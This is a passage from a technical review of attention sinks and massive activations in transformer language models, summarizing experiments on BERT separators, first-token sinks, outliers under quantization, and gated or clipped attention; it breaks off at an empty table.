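The gradient with respect to the separator's attention weight is small whenever the separator's value vector v_j is small, however much attention the separator receives. It also holds the other weights fixed, whereas softmax gives any attention taken from the separator to other tokens. In the earlier worked example, the gradient for the first token would be close to zero, although blocking that token makes the head's output about nineteen times longer. Gradients also predict only the effect of small changes to the weights, and moving most of a head's attention elsewhere is a large change. The test therefore supports the claim that the separators add little, but does not show what the heads would do without them.

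### Norm-weighted attention

Clark and colleagues had not explained how a head could give a token most of its attention and still take almost nothing from it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, answered this by measuring the length of the vector that each token contributes:

‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, where f(x) = (x W_V + b_V) W_O

Here α_ij is the attention weight, x_j is the vector of token j as it enters the attention block, and b_V is a learned constant. So f(x_j) is the value vector multiplied by the output matrix W_O.

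Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to the same BERT model and to Clark's data. The separators still had very large weights, but their contributions were generally small because the weight and the length of f(x) tended to cancel out. The rank correlation between the two was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

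Among ordinary words, rarer ones had longer vectors. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of f(x) but only 0.06 with attention weight, so a plot of the weights would miss most of the difference in how BERT treats common and rare words.

They also tested the measure on a transformer that translates German into English. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest weight or the largest norm, then compared these pairs with alignments made by people. In the best layer, using the norm instead of the weight lowered the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%. Two programs built for word alignment had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The largest weight was often on the token that marks the end of the sentence, which has short vectors, much like BERT's separators.

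Those figures come from pairing each German word with the English word the model has just received as input. Pairing it instead with the English word the model is about to produce gives error rates of 47.7% for weights and 41.4% for norms. The choice of pairing mattered more than the choice of measure. Agreement with human alignments shows only that the norms give a map that is more plausible in the sense used in the 2019 dispute.

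Kobayashi and colleagues took the small contributions as support for the no-op account, but they did not alter BERT to test it. A small norm is a reason to expect that removing the contribution will have little effect, but a similar expectation proved wrong for the start token of the robot model.

### From doing nothing to extreme activations

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort examined separator tokens while working on an engineering problem. Storing activations as 8-bit integers saves time and memory but leaves only 256 levels to cover the range of values. One enormous activation stretches that range so far that ordinary values round to the same few levels.

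In a study of a BERT model, activations more than six standard deviations from the mean were counted as outliers. In the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11, outliers occurred in only seven of the 768 entries of each token's vector, and over 97% of them were at separators, periods and commas. The entry with the most outliers was matched to one attention head, which gave nearly all its attention to the same tokens, where its value vectors were small. This match is doubtful because a head's matrices read all 768 entries, but the overlap between outliers and heavily attended tokens does not depend on it.

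Bondarenko and colleagues proposed that the attempt to do nothing causes the outliers, in four steps:

1. To leave a token unchanged, a head gives nearly all its attention to common tokens with little meaning, whose values training has made small.
2. All other weights must then be close to zero. Under softmax, the ratio of two weights is the exponential of the difference between their scores. A word gets a thousandth of the separator's attention if its score is 6.9 lower, and a millionth if it is 13.8 lower. A weight of exactly zero would need an infinite gap.
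3. The model rescales each vector between blocks, which shrinks large entries. For the gap to survive, the previous feed-forward block must produce enormous values.
4. Softmax never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the gap wider, and the outliers grow as training continues.

If this is right, a model that has an easier way to do nothing should develop smaller outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two changes, and trained new models with each. The first, *clipped softmax*, stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

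clip((ζ − γ) · softmax(x) + γ, 0, 1), with ζ ≥ 1 and γ ≤ 0

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.025, the best setting reported for BERT, every weight below about 0.024 becomes exactly zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens gives each of them 0.008, so all its weights become zero and it can output nothing without needing a sink. Clipped weights also pass back no gradient, which removes the pressure in step 4. As the hypothesis predicts, stretching only the upper end, with ζ above 1 and γ at 0, did not reliably reduce the outliers.

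The second change, *gated attention*, multiplies each head's output by a gate that a very small network computes from the token's own vector. Qwen3-Next later used this kind of gate.

The table shows results for BERT, OPT (a small language model), and a vision transformer that classifies images. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The largest activation is an average over test inputs.

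| Model and measure | Attention | Largest activation | Full-precision score | 8-bit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, perplexity | Standard | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| | Clipped softmax | 21.5 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
| | Gated | 39.2 | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| OPT, perplexity | Standard | 87.7 | 15.96 | 39.46 |
| | Clipped softmax | 63.2 | 16.29 | 37.20 |
| | Gated | 8.7 | 15.55 | 16.02 |
| Vision transformer, accuracy (%) | Standard | 359 | 80.75 | 69.24 |
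| | Clipped softmax | 69.3 | 80.24 | 78.71 |
| | Gated | 86.0 | 80.62 | 79.16 |

In BERT, clipped softmax and the attention gate each nearly eliminated the outliers, and 8-bit storage, which had severely degraded the model's performance, then did almost no harm. Clipped softmax failed in OPT, where a measure of how far extreme values dominate rose more than ninefold, and Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation. The gate also lowered the largest activation in a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT from 428 to 67, but 8-bit storage still raised that model's perplexity from 12.21 to 29.95.

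Each group of rows compares models with otherwise matching settings, unlike the paper's main comparison for the vision transformer, where the modified versions also had an extra rescaling step at the input. Adding this step to the standard model without changing its attention lowered the largest activation from 359 to 81 and raised 8-bit accuracy to 79.62%. Most of the outliers in that model can therefore be removed without giving the heads a new way to do nothing.

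The BERT results match what the hypothesis predicted and are good evidence for it, but they do not prove it. A model trained with a gate or clipped softmax may differ from ordinary BERT in other ways, and any of those differences could have reduced the outliers.

### Later tests and assessments

A similar redesign gave a different result in *From Attention to Activation*. Adding 1 to the softmax denominator in a GPT-2-style model cut the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%, but the outliers remained. The paper attributes them to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Kurtosis, a measure of extreme values that is about 3 for a normal distribution, was 140 after training with Adam and about 3 after plain gradient descent, although the model trained with gradient descent was worse at predicting text.

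The persistence of the outliers does not refute the four steps, because even with the added 1, which acts like an extra token with a score of 0 and a value of zero, a head can do nothing only by pushing all its other scores far below 0. A more serious objection in the same paper is that outliers appear at every position in the text, not only at the token that attracts the attention. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues for the reverse order of cause and effect, in which one layer first enlarges the first token's activations, and this, rather than softmax, produces the attention sink.

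*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, treats the no-op theory as one of several complementary accounts. It counts the small values of sink tokens as observational support, and the success of gates and modified softmax functions as strong causal support. These results are fair evidence that the softmax constraint helps to produce sinks, but they do not establish what a given sink does in a trained model. According to the survey, researchers have barely studied how attention and values develop together during training, and it is unclear why the values shrink. One proposal in the survey is a feedback loop in which high attention to a token drives its value down and the small value then attracts more attention.

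Models that rank passages by their relevance to a search query allow more direct tests of the separators. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) set chosen attention weights to zero in three such models, all based on BERT. They did not rescale the remaining weights, so the edit removed a token's contribution without increasing the weight on other tokens. When they blocked all attention within and between the query and the passage but kept attention to and from the special tokens, rankings on familiar kinds of data were no better than random. The separators therefore did not pass on enough information to replace direct attention among the query and passage tokens.

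Vast and colleagues then stopped the query and the passage from sending anything directly to the classification token, which the models use to compute the final score. The largest model did worse than random, but the middle-sized one did better than random, which suggests that its separators hold some information about relevance. The smallest model kept about 80% of its performance even when the classification token could receive information only from itself. Vast and colleagues attribute this to a leak in their method. Information probably leaks through the weight that the classification token gives itself, because softmax computes that weight from the whole input before the experimenters zero the other weights.

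*Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking* (2019) tested removing the tokens themselves. Removing the classification and separator tokens from the input lowered the ranking score by 15%, while removing common words such as "the" had no effect. The paper attributes this to BERT using the special tokens to tell the query from the passage. A separator can therefore matter as a boundary marker even if most of the attention it receives has no function.

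## Why language models attend to the first token

In language models that generate text from left to right, the first token attracts attention much as the separators do in BERT. This token is often a special start token without meaning, but if a text begins with an ordinary word, that word usually becomes the attention sink.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, introduced the usual way to count such sinks. For each head, they average the attention that the T tokens of a text give to the first one:

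α_1 = (1/T) Σ_i A_i1

A head has a sink if α_1 exceeds 0.3, a threshold set by convention, and the *sink rate* of a model is the share of its heads that have one. Gu and colleagues use texts of 64 tokens because the rate tends to fall as texts get longer. The measure covers only attention weights, so a high sink rate does not by itself mean that the heads do nothing.

On ordinary text, the sink rate was 77% in GPT2-XL, 92% in Llama 2 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B. Random tokens lowered it only to 70%, 90% and 91%, so the sink does not depend on meaningful text. Repeating a single token removed the sink from the Llama models, but GPT2-XL still had a rate of 62%. In the Llama models, averaging identical values gives the same value, so every copy of the token ends up with the same vector as the first and the copies share the attention. GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at each position, which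 keeps the first token distinct.

### Dropping the first tokens from memory

A language model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. In a long conversation the cache becomes too large, and a simple remedy is to keep only the entries for the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, using Llama 2 13B with a cache that held 1,024 tokens.

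| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The 1,024 most recent | 5,158.07 |
| The first 4 and the 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

Without the first tokens, the model can hardly predict text. In *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, MIT HAN Lab, the group behind the study, describes the output as complete gibberish. It adds that models that keep the first four tokens remain stable over more than four million tokens.

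Line breaks at the start of the text work almost as well as the original words, even though they carry no information about the text. The model therefore needs tokens in those positions to attend to, whatever the tokens are. As in the earlier worked example, a head that normally adds almost nothing to the residual stream adds a large vector when it can't attend to its sink.

A sink forms on the first token by default, but it can form elsewhere. When Gu and colleagues trained small models on texts that always had the same token in the second or third position, the sink formed on that token instead. Xiao and colleagues trained two models of 160 million parameters, one of them with an extra learned token at the start of every text. That model needed only the extra token in its cache to stay stable, while the ordinary model needed several initial tokens. The two models learned at about the same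 rate.

### An attractive key and an empty value

In Llama 3 8B, the first token gets a high attention score from almost every query, even though its keys are unusually short. The score is the product ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the query and the key. Gu and colleagues found that queries throughout a text point in nearly the same direction as the first token's key, which more than makes up for the key's short length. They describe the token as a *key bias*, a fixed addition to the scores that does not depend on the content of the text.

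To test this, they trained small models, with about 60 million parameters excluding word embeddings, and gave each attention head something extra that could take the first token's place.

| Extra part | Sink rate on the extra part | Sink rate on the first token | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| Learned token before the text | 74.12% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and learned value | 72.76% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
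| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | – | 17.53% | 3.73 |

The fourth row is the most informative. An extra key with a value of zero cannot contribute anything to a head's output, but the sink moved entirely to that key, and the model predicted text as well as before. Gu and colleagues then fixed the extra value at progressively longer vectors. With the longest, the sink rate on the extra key fell to 1.5% and the rate on the first token rose to 25.9%. A sink with a long value adds much the same vector to every token that attends to it. Such broadcast sinks occur in vision transformers, but these language models learned to attend where it added little.

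The key bias draws attention to the sink, which, on the no-op account, lets a head make almost no change. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) gives an example from the first layer of Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

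For some heads, attention to the first token depends on the type of text rather than on a single token. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* cites a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to many different tokens in computer code but only to the first token in Wikipedia articles. Whether this head can be removed depends on the input, as in the toy task of Fesser and colleagues.

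### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues propose another reason why heads that do nothing help a model. Attention averages information from different tokens, and repeated averaging makes their vectors more alike. In a deep model or a long text, the vectors could become too similar for later layers to distinguish. Barbero and colleagues call this *over-mixing* and argue that attention sinks slow it down.

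They measure mixing by how strongly the final vector of token j responds to a small change in the initial vector of token i, and they prove an upper bound for a model with L layers:

‖∂v_j(L) / ∂v_i(0)‖ ≤ C^L · Σ_paths (ᾱ_1 · ᾱ_2 · … · ᾱ_L)

The constant C limits how much each layer can enlarge a change. The sum runs over all paths from i to j, and each ᾱ is the attention along one step of the path, summed over the heads, plus a fixed amount if the step stays at the same token. Suppose a model has three layers with one head each, and every token gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token. A path that moves from one later token to another in every layer then has a product of at most 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, so it omits how changing a token affects where the heads attend.

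More layers, more heads and longer texts all create more paths, so Barbero and colleagues predicted stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. They tested the second prediction by training models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token pieces had almost no sinks, while those trained on much longer pieces had many, although all reached similar losses.

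The best evidence for the over-mixing account is that sinks were stronger in models trained on longer texts, when the models differed in no other way. A plain no-op account does not predict this result, since a head with nothing to add must put its attention somewhere in a short text too. Similarly, Gu and colleagues found that sinks did not form when they restricted attention during training to a small window of recent tokens.

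To test the first prediction, Barbero and colleagues compared the three Llama 3.1 models, using a stricter threshold of 0.8. The sink rate was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. This is consistent with over-mixing, but it could also be because the additional heads in larger models are more specialized and therefore inactive most of the time.

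They also changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, from "greatest" to "best", and found that the effect spread much more through the layers when they removed the start token. However, removing a token that a model has always seen can damage the model in other ways. In one of their own small models, trained with a start token at the beginning of every text, removing it lowered the sink rate from 91% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which is a rise in perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. Gemma's greater sensitivity to the changed word may partly result from similar damage.

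Other parts of a transformer might also counteract over-mixing. The residual stream keeps each token's old vector, and the value matrices could in principle push tokens apart again. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) therefore tested whether spreading attention more evenly makes tokens more alike, and found that it usually does (*Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*). When they replaced the attention in Llama 3 8B with equal weights, the token vectors became considerably more similar, and the same happened in three other models.

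A head can also avoid mixing tokens without a sink. If every token attends only to itself, which Súkeník and colleagues call *diagonal attention*, no information passes between tokens. Each token still receives its own value, so diagonal attention is not a no-op, but it would be enough to prevent over-mixing. Heads with at least 40% of their attention on this pattern made up 9.5% of heads in Gemma 7B, 6% in GPT-2 medium and 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B.

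Súkeník and colleagues attribute the rarity of diagonal attention to its need for larger parameters, which training usually penalizes. A sink needs only one key that matches every query, whereas diagonal attention needs a separate match for each token. In a simplified case with n token vectors at right angles to each other, the penalty is proportional to √n for a sink and to n for diagonal attention. For 1,024 tokens, the penalty for diagonal attention is 32 times as large. Keeping tokens apart prevents over-mixing, and the smaller penalty helps explain why models do this with a sink.

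### A task that softmax attention cannot solve without a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* turns the on-or-off behavior of the apostrophe head into a mathematical task. Each input has a start token, one trigger token at a random position, and ordinary tokens everywhere else. Every token except the start token carries random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger. At every other position, it must output zero. For the input s, a, b, t, c, where s is the start token and t is the trigger, the correct outputs are 0, 0, 0, (a + b + t)/3 and 0.

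The exact theorem for single-layer softmax models is that for any small numbers ε and δ, there is an error level η such that if the model's worst error on the task is at most η, then with probability at least 1 − δ it puts at least 1 − ε of its attention on the start token at every position except the trigger.

The proof relies on each token having only one value vector in a head, which every token that attends to it receives. If the model gives a substantial share of its attention at position c to token a, the value of a must be almost zero, because the output at c must be almost zero and the proof shows that the values of other tokens cannot reliably cancel the contribution of a. But then the model cannot include a in the average at the trigger, so it fails the task. Only the start token can have a value of zero without harm, because it never belongs to the average.

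ReLU attention avoids the problem. It replaces each negative score with zero and divides by the number of tokens so far. The paper constructs a model whose scores are positive at the trigger and zero everywhere else. This model solves the task perfectly and never attends to the start token. In experiments with inputs of 16 tokens, softmax models developed strong sinks during training and ReLU models did not.

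Gu and colleagues had already found a similar contrast in language models. When they replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, the sink rate was 0.4%, compared with 18% for softmax. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to 1, the sink rate rose to 30%. The requirement that weights sum to 1 therefore seems to matter more than the shape of the softmax function.

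For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only a sink in at least one layer, at one or more positions. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head gave the start token almost no attention. The theorems also leave out feed-forward blocks and the residual stream, and assume one head per layer. They explain why some heads in a softmax model need a sink, but not why 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B have one.

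Súkeník and colleagues object that the proof implicitly assumes that any two tokens that can occur together in a text can also occur directly after the start token. They prove a related result without this assumption, for heads that must copy an earlier token in some cases and output zero in others. Such a head cannot output zero by attending to several tokens whose values cancel, or by having a token with a value of zero attend to itself, if later tokens may need to copy the same values. The result requires certain conditions on how the token vectors are arranged, and these held in the pretrained models that Súkeník and colleagues measured.

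### How models single out the first token

In a model that reads from left to right, the first token can attend only to itself. Every later token receives an average of several values, which tends to cancel their differences and leave what they have in common. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, describe this with a simple formula. If all values have length 1 and share a common part of length a, then the expected squared length of a head's output is

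a² + (1 − a²) Σ_i p_i²

where p_i is the attention given to token i. The common part a² stays the same, but the individual part shrinks as attention spreads. With a² = 0.25, the individual part is 0.75 for the first token and only about 0.012 for a token that attends equally to 64 others. In Llama 3.1 8B without a start token, the output of the first attention block does get shorter along the text, from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at position 64.

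Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested this explanation by intervening on Llama 2 7B. When they prevented the token at position 10 from attending to any earlier token, while letting later tokens attend as usual, that token became a new sink. Enlarging the difference between its attention output and the average output had the same effect, but scaling up the whole output vector did not.

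Li and colleagues conclude that the variance of the output, not its length, triggers the sink, but lengthening the whole vector increases its variance just as much. Only the successful edit makes the individual part larger relative to the common part. This higher ratio also distinguishes the first token in Peng and colleagues' formula, so the two studies are more similar than their descriptions suggest.

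In Llama 2 7B, the first token's unusual vector strongly activates one unit in an early feed-forward block. That unit writes almost entirely to a few entries of the residual stream, which produces a massive activation, a hidden value far larger than the others. After the model rescales the vector for the next attention block, its largest entry is 263 times the average one. The vector then points in nearly the same direction whatever the first token is, so its key is nearly constant, and the model can learn queries that match it.

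Peng and colleagues found that this process does not need a special start token. When they removed the start token from Llama 3.1 8B, the sink rate fell in the first two layers but stayed at 95% in the later layers. With the start token, the rate for the whole model was 94%, about twice what Barbero and colleagues reported for the same model, mainly because the two studies used different thresholds.

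GPT-2 singles out the first token in another way. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink to an interaction between three parts:

- a learned bias, which adds the same vector to every query in a head
- the position vector of the first token, after the first feed-forward block has transformed it
- the key matrices, which turn the largest entries of that transformed vector into a key that matches the bias.

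An experiment on the smallest GPT-2 model altered each part and measured the average attention from the second half of each text to the first token in layers 4 to 11.

| Change | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the position vector of the second | 0.017 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 |
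| Swap the transformed position vectors of tokens 1 and 28 | 0.035 |
| Swap their original position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's word vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Set the three most relevant columns of the key matrices to zero | 0.367 |
| Set three random columns to zero | 0.563 |

The last rows are controls. Removing the identity of the first word had no effect, and three chosen columns of the key matrices mattered while random columns did not. These experiments show what produces the sink but not what it is for, because they measure only attention, not how well the model predicts text.

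None of the three parts is necessary for sinks in general. Many models have no query biases. The models that Gu and colleagues trained without position vectors had a sink rate of 20%, and other researchers have found sinks in transformers without feed-forward blocks. Training thus seems to produce sinks from whatever parts an architecture has. Ran-Milo and colleagues warn that an edit that removes the sink from one model may fail in another, and that a new architecture without one of these parts may develop a sink in another way.

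### Designs that give attention another outlet

Some recent models include a deliberate substitute for the sink. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one of them, the constant in the softmax denominator. OpenAI let each head learn its own constant b:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_m exp(s_im))

Here s_ij is the usual attention score. If b is 8 and a hundred tokens all have a score of 0, together they receive only about 3% of the attention, and the rest goes to no token. If one more token has a score of 12, it receives 98%. Adding b is nearly the same as adding a key with a value of zero, as in the experiments of Gu and colleagues, except that b does not depend on the query.

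The constant is especially useful in gpt-oss because every other layer can attend only to the latest 128 tokens. In those layers, most tokens in a long text cannot attend to the first token, and Gu and colleagues found that the oldest token they can attend to does not usually become a sink instead. OpenAI did not release matching models without the constant, so we can't tell from gpt-oss how much the constant helps.

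Gated attention has had more direct tests. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 3.5 trillion tokens with the kind of gate that Bondarenko and colleagues had tried in BERT. These models had no attention sink, and gating consistently improved performance. Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the gates often being close to zero, and partly to a gate letting a head compute functions that a purely linear step cannot.

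Peng and colleagues compared a gate, which weakens the sink, with a design that strengthens it. Their *forced sink* reserves a few entries of the residual stream for the first token and the remaining entries for all other tokens, so every layer can recognize the first token immediately. They trained models of about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens and gave the ungated models extra parameters to match the size of the gate. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on five multiple-choice tests, with the sink rate in brackets.

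| Learning rate | Standard attention | Gate | Forced sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 52.26 (54%) | 54.55 (0.5%) | 54.60 (71%) |
| 0.0004 | 53.38 (68%) | 55.36 (0.8%) | 55.35 (75%) |
| 0.0005 | 54.03 (33%) | 55.97 (not given) | 55.94 (76%) |

Removing the sink and strengthening it each improved the scores by about two percentage points. In Peng and colleagues' table, the gated models did equally well with almost no sinks, and standard attention scored best where its sink rate was lowest. These results contradict their conclusion that a higher sink rate consistently goes with better performance. A better explanation is that both designs give heads an easy way to do nothing early in training, either by closing a gate or by attending to a token that is easy to find.

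Language models can therefore be designed to work without a sink, even though many trained models depend on one. Removing the sink from a trained model tests whether that model relies on it, and the loss of 7.56 in the experiment by Barbero and colleagues shows how strong that reliance can be. Testing whether language modeling requires a sink at all means training new models without one, and several such models perform as well as ordinary ones or better. In these designs, a head can still contribute almost nothing when it has nothing useful to add.

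Even a trained model does not always need its attention sink. When Peng and colleagues removed the start token from Mistral 7B, the sink rate fell from 87% to 2%, but the loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the token left most of the sink in place and raised the loss from 2.66 to 2.79. The test texts had at most 64 tokens, so Mistral might still need the sink for longer texts, where over-mixing should be a greater risk.

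It is less certain that models need the function itself. Li and colleagues kept softmax but rescaled every head's output to a standard length before applying the output matrix. A head then cannot produce a small output by attending to a token with a small value, because the rescaling enlarges it again. The sink largely disappeared, as the no-op account predicts, but the models did not get worse. Averaged over four training runs, loss on new text fell from 2.781 to 2.742. The heads may have learned another way to do nothing, such as producing vectors that the output matrix maps to almost zero, or they may have needed a no-op less often than the theory suggests. Li and colleagues did not test which explanation is right, and they trained only models with 152 million parameters.

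## Very large activations that models depend on

Massive activations carry almost no information about the text, yet removing them can destroy a language model's ability to predict it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count an activation as massive if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median size at that depth in the residual stream. The table shows the largest ones they found in three models, ignoring signs.

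| Model | Five largest activations | Median |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477; 157 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 51; 47 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468; 303 | 0.3 |

For a short sentence, the residual stream of LLaMA2-7B holds about 40,000 activations after each layer, and at most four of them are massive. They occur in two of the 4,096 channels (the entries of each token's vector), at the first token and at the first period or line break. They appear suddenly in the second of 32 layers and stay nearly constant until layer 30. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occur only at the first token, while Mixtral also has them at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

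### Setting the values to zero or to their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues edited the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual. They tried setting the values to zero and, separately, replacing each value with its mean over 100 other texts. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests.

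| Edit | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing at most four very large activations in LLaMA2-7B lowered its accuracy to about the level of guessing. Replacing them with their averages from unrelated texts barely affected performance. In a control test, zeroing the same number of activations of about median size did not lower performance.

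Together, the results suggest that massive activations work like a bias term, the constant b in a formula such as y = Wx + b. The model depends on these values being present, but not on their varying with the input. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest one varies a little, with a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, but removing this variation does not reduce the model's performance.

The control matches the number of edited activations but not the size of the edit. Zeroing a value of 0.2 changes it by 0.2, whereas zeroing the largest massive activation changes it by more than 2,500. The control therefore rules out only the possibility that any edit to a few values at this layer breaks the model. The mean replacement is a better comparison because it typically changes the largest value by around a hundred, several hundred times the median activation, without harming the model.

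### Models that tolerate the removal

The zeroing experiments covered only two language models, both from the LLaMA2 family. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) repeated them on 18 models. One of these, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text for most of the others, with a start token before each text.

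| Model | Unedited | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172.25 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
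| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

Setting the very large activations to their mean did little or no harm to any of the models, which supports the claim that these activations carry little information. But not all models depend on them. Setting them to zero ruined LLaMA, Mistral, OLMo-7B and Gemma-7B, but hardly changed GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT. The results also differed widely within the Gemma family.

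Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would perform worse after zeroing. They noticed a weak pattern in which zeroing tends to do more damage when the values rise sharply in the first few layers, stay constant through the middle and fall sharply at the end. Gemma-7B is an exception.

This pattern suggests that some of the harmless removals were incomplete, because the edit is made at only one layer. In Phi-2 and OPT the massive activations build up gradually over many layers, and in Falcon-2-11B they grow in several steps, so later layers could restore much of what the edit removed. In LLaMA-2-7B one layer writes nearly the whole value, and no later layer replaces it. Zeroing the same entries after every layer would show whether the models that the edit did not harm can work without them.

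### How a model writes, uses and cancels a spike

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations, which they call spikes, through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write the spike into the residual stream, where it stays until one or more blocks near the end cancel it by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks (two per layer), the fourth block writes the spike and the 62nd cancels it.

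The blocks that write the spike are usually feed-forward blocks. In these models, such a block multiplies two linear functions of its input together, after passing one of them through a curve that is nearly a straight line for large positive values. For the tokens that get spikes, the output in channel k is therefore approximately quadratic, and a single direction s dominates it:

output_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)² = λ_k d cos²θ

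Here h is the token's vector after rescaling, with d entries and length √d, and θ is the angle between h and s. The gain λ_k is very large in a few channels and small in the rest. The output scales with the square of the cosine, so a token with a cosine of 0.8 gets 1,600 times the output of one with a cosine of 0.02. The spike channels share nearly the same direction s, so they become large at the same tokens, in nearly fixed proportions.

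The first token reliably aligns with s because it can attend only to itself. The attention block therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and training has shaped this map to turn the token's vector toward s. In the seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced a spike when placed first. Periods and line breaks produce spikes in a similar way, since they attend mostly to themselves in early layers.

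Before the next attention block, the model rescales the vector to length √d, which is 64 in Llama 2 7B. The sizes reported for this model show what happens. Suppose that the values 2,622 and 1,547 belong to one token, 802 and 477 to another, and all other entries have a size of 0.2. Ignoring signs and learned scaling factors, rescaling gives:

| | Larger spike | Smaller spike | Each other entry |
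|---|---|---|---|
| Token with 2,622 and 1,547 | 55.1 | 32.5 | 0.004 |
| Token with 802 and 477 | 55.0 | 32.7 | 0.014 |
| Either token with its spikes set to zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two tokens' spikes differ threefold in size, but the tokens end up with almost the same vector, and the remaining differences are too small to matter. The spikes also make up nearly all of the vector's squared length, so they can distort any measure based on squared error, including those used for sparse autoencoders. Many later attention heads turn this nearly constant vector into the key of an attention sink.

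Rescaling also explains the earlier experiments. Replacing a spike with its mean has little effect because it hardly changes the vector's direction, and rescaling preserves only the direction. Zeroing the spikes removes two numbers, but after rescaling, the other 4,094 entries of the token with the larger spikes are about 240 times larger. The token no longer produces the key that later heads match, so those heads lose their attention sink. Zeroing raises LLaMA2-13B's perplexity to 5,729, similar to the 5,158 that resulted from dropping the first tokens from the same model's memory.

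A model can depend on a very large activation without needing every part of the resulting vector. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* masked some of the dimensions that feed this activation into attention in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, without further training. Scores on five tests rose by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points.

### Training models without spikes

Engineers have good reason to want models without spikes. In Gemma 3, for example, spikes exceed the range of a common 16-bit number format and turn into infinities. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether language models need spikes or sinks by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design or training at a time.

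| Change | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
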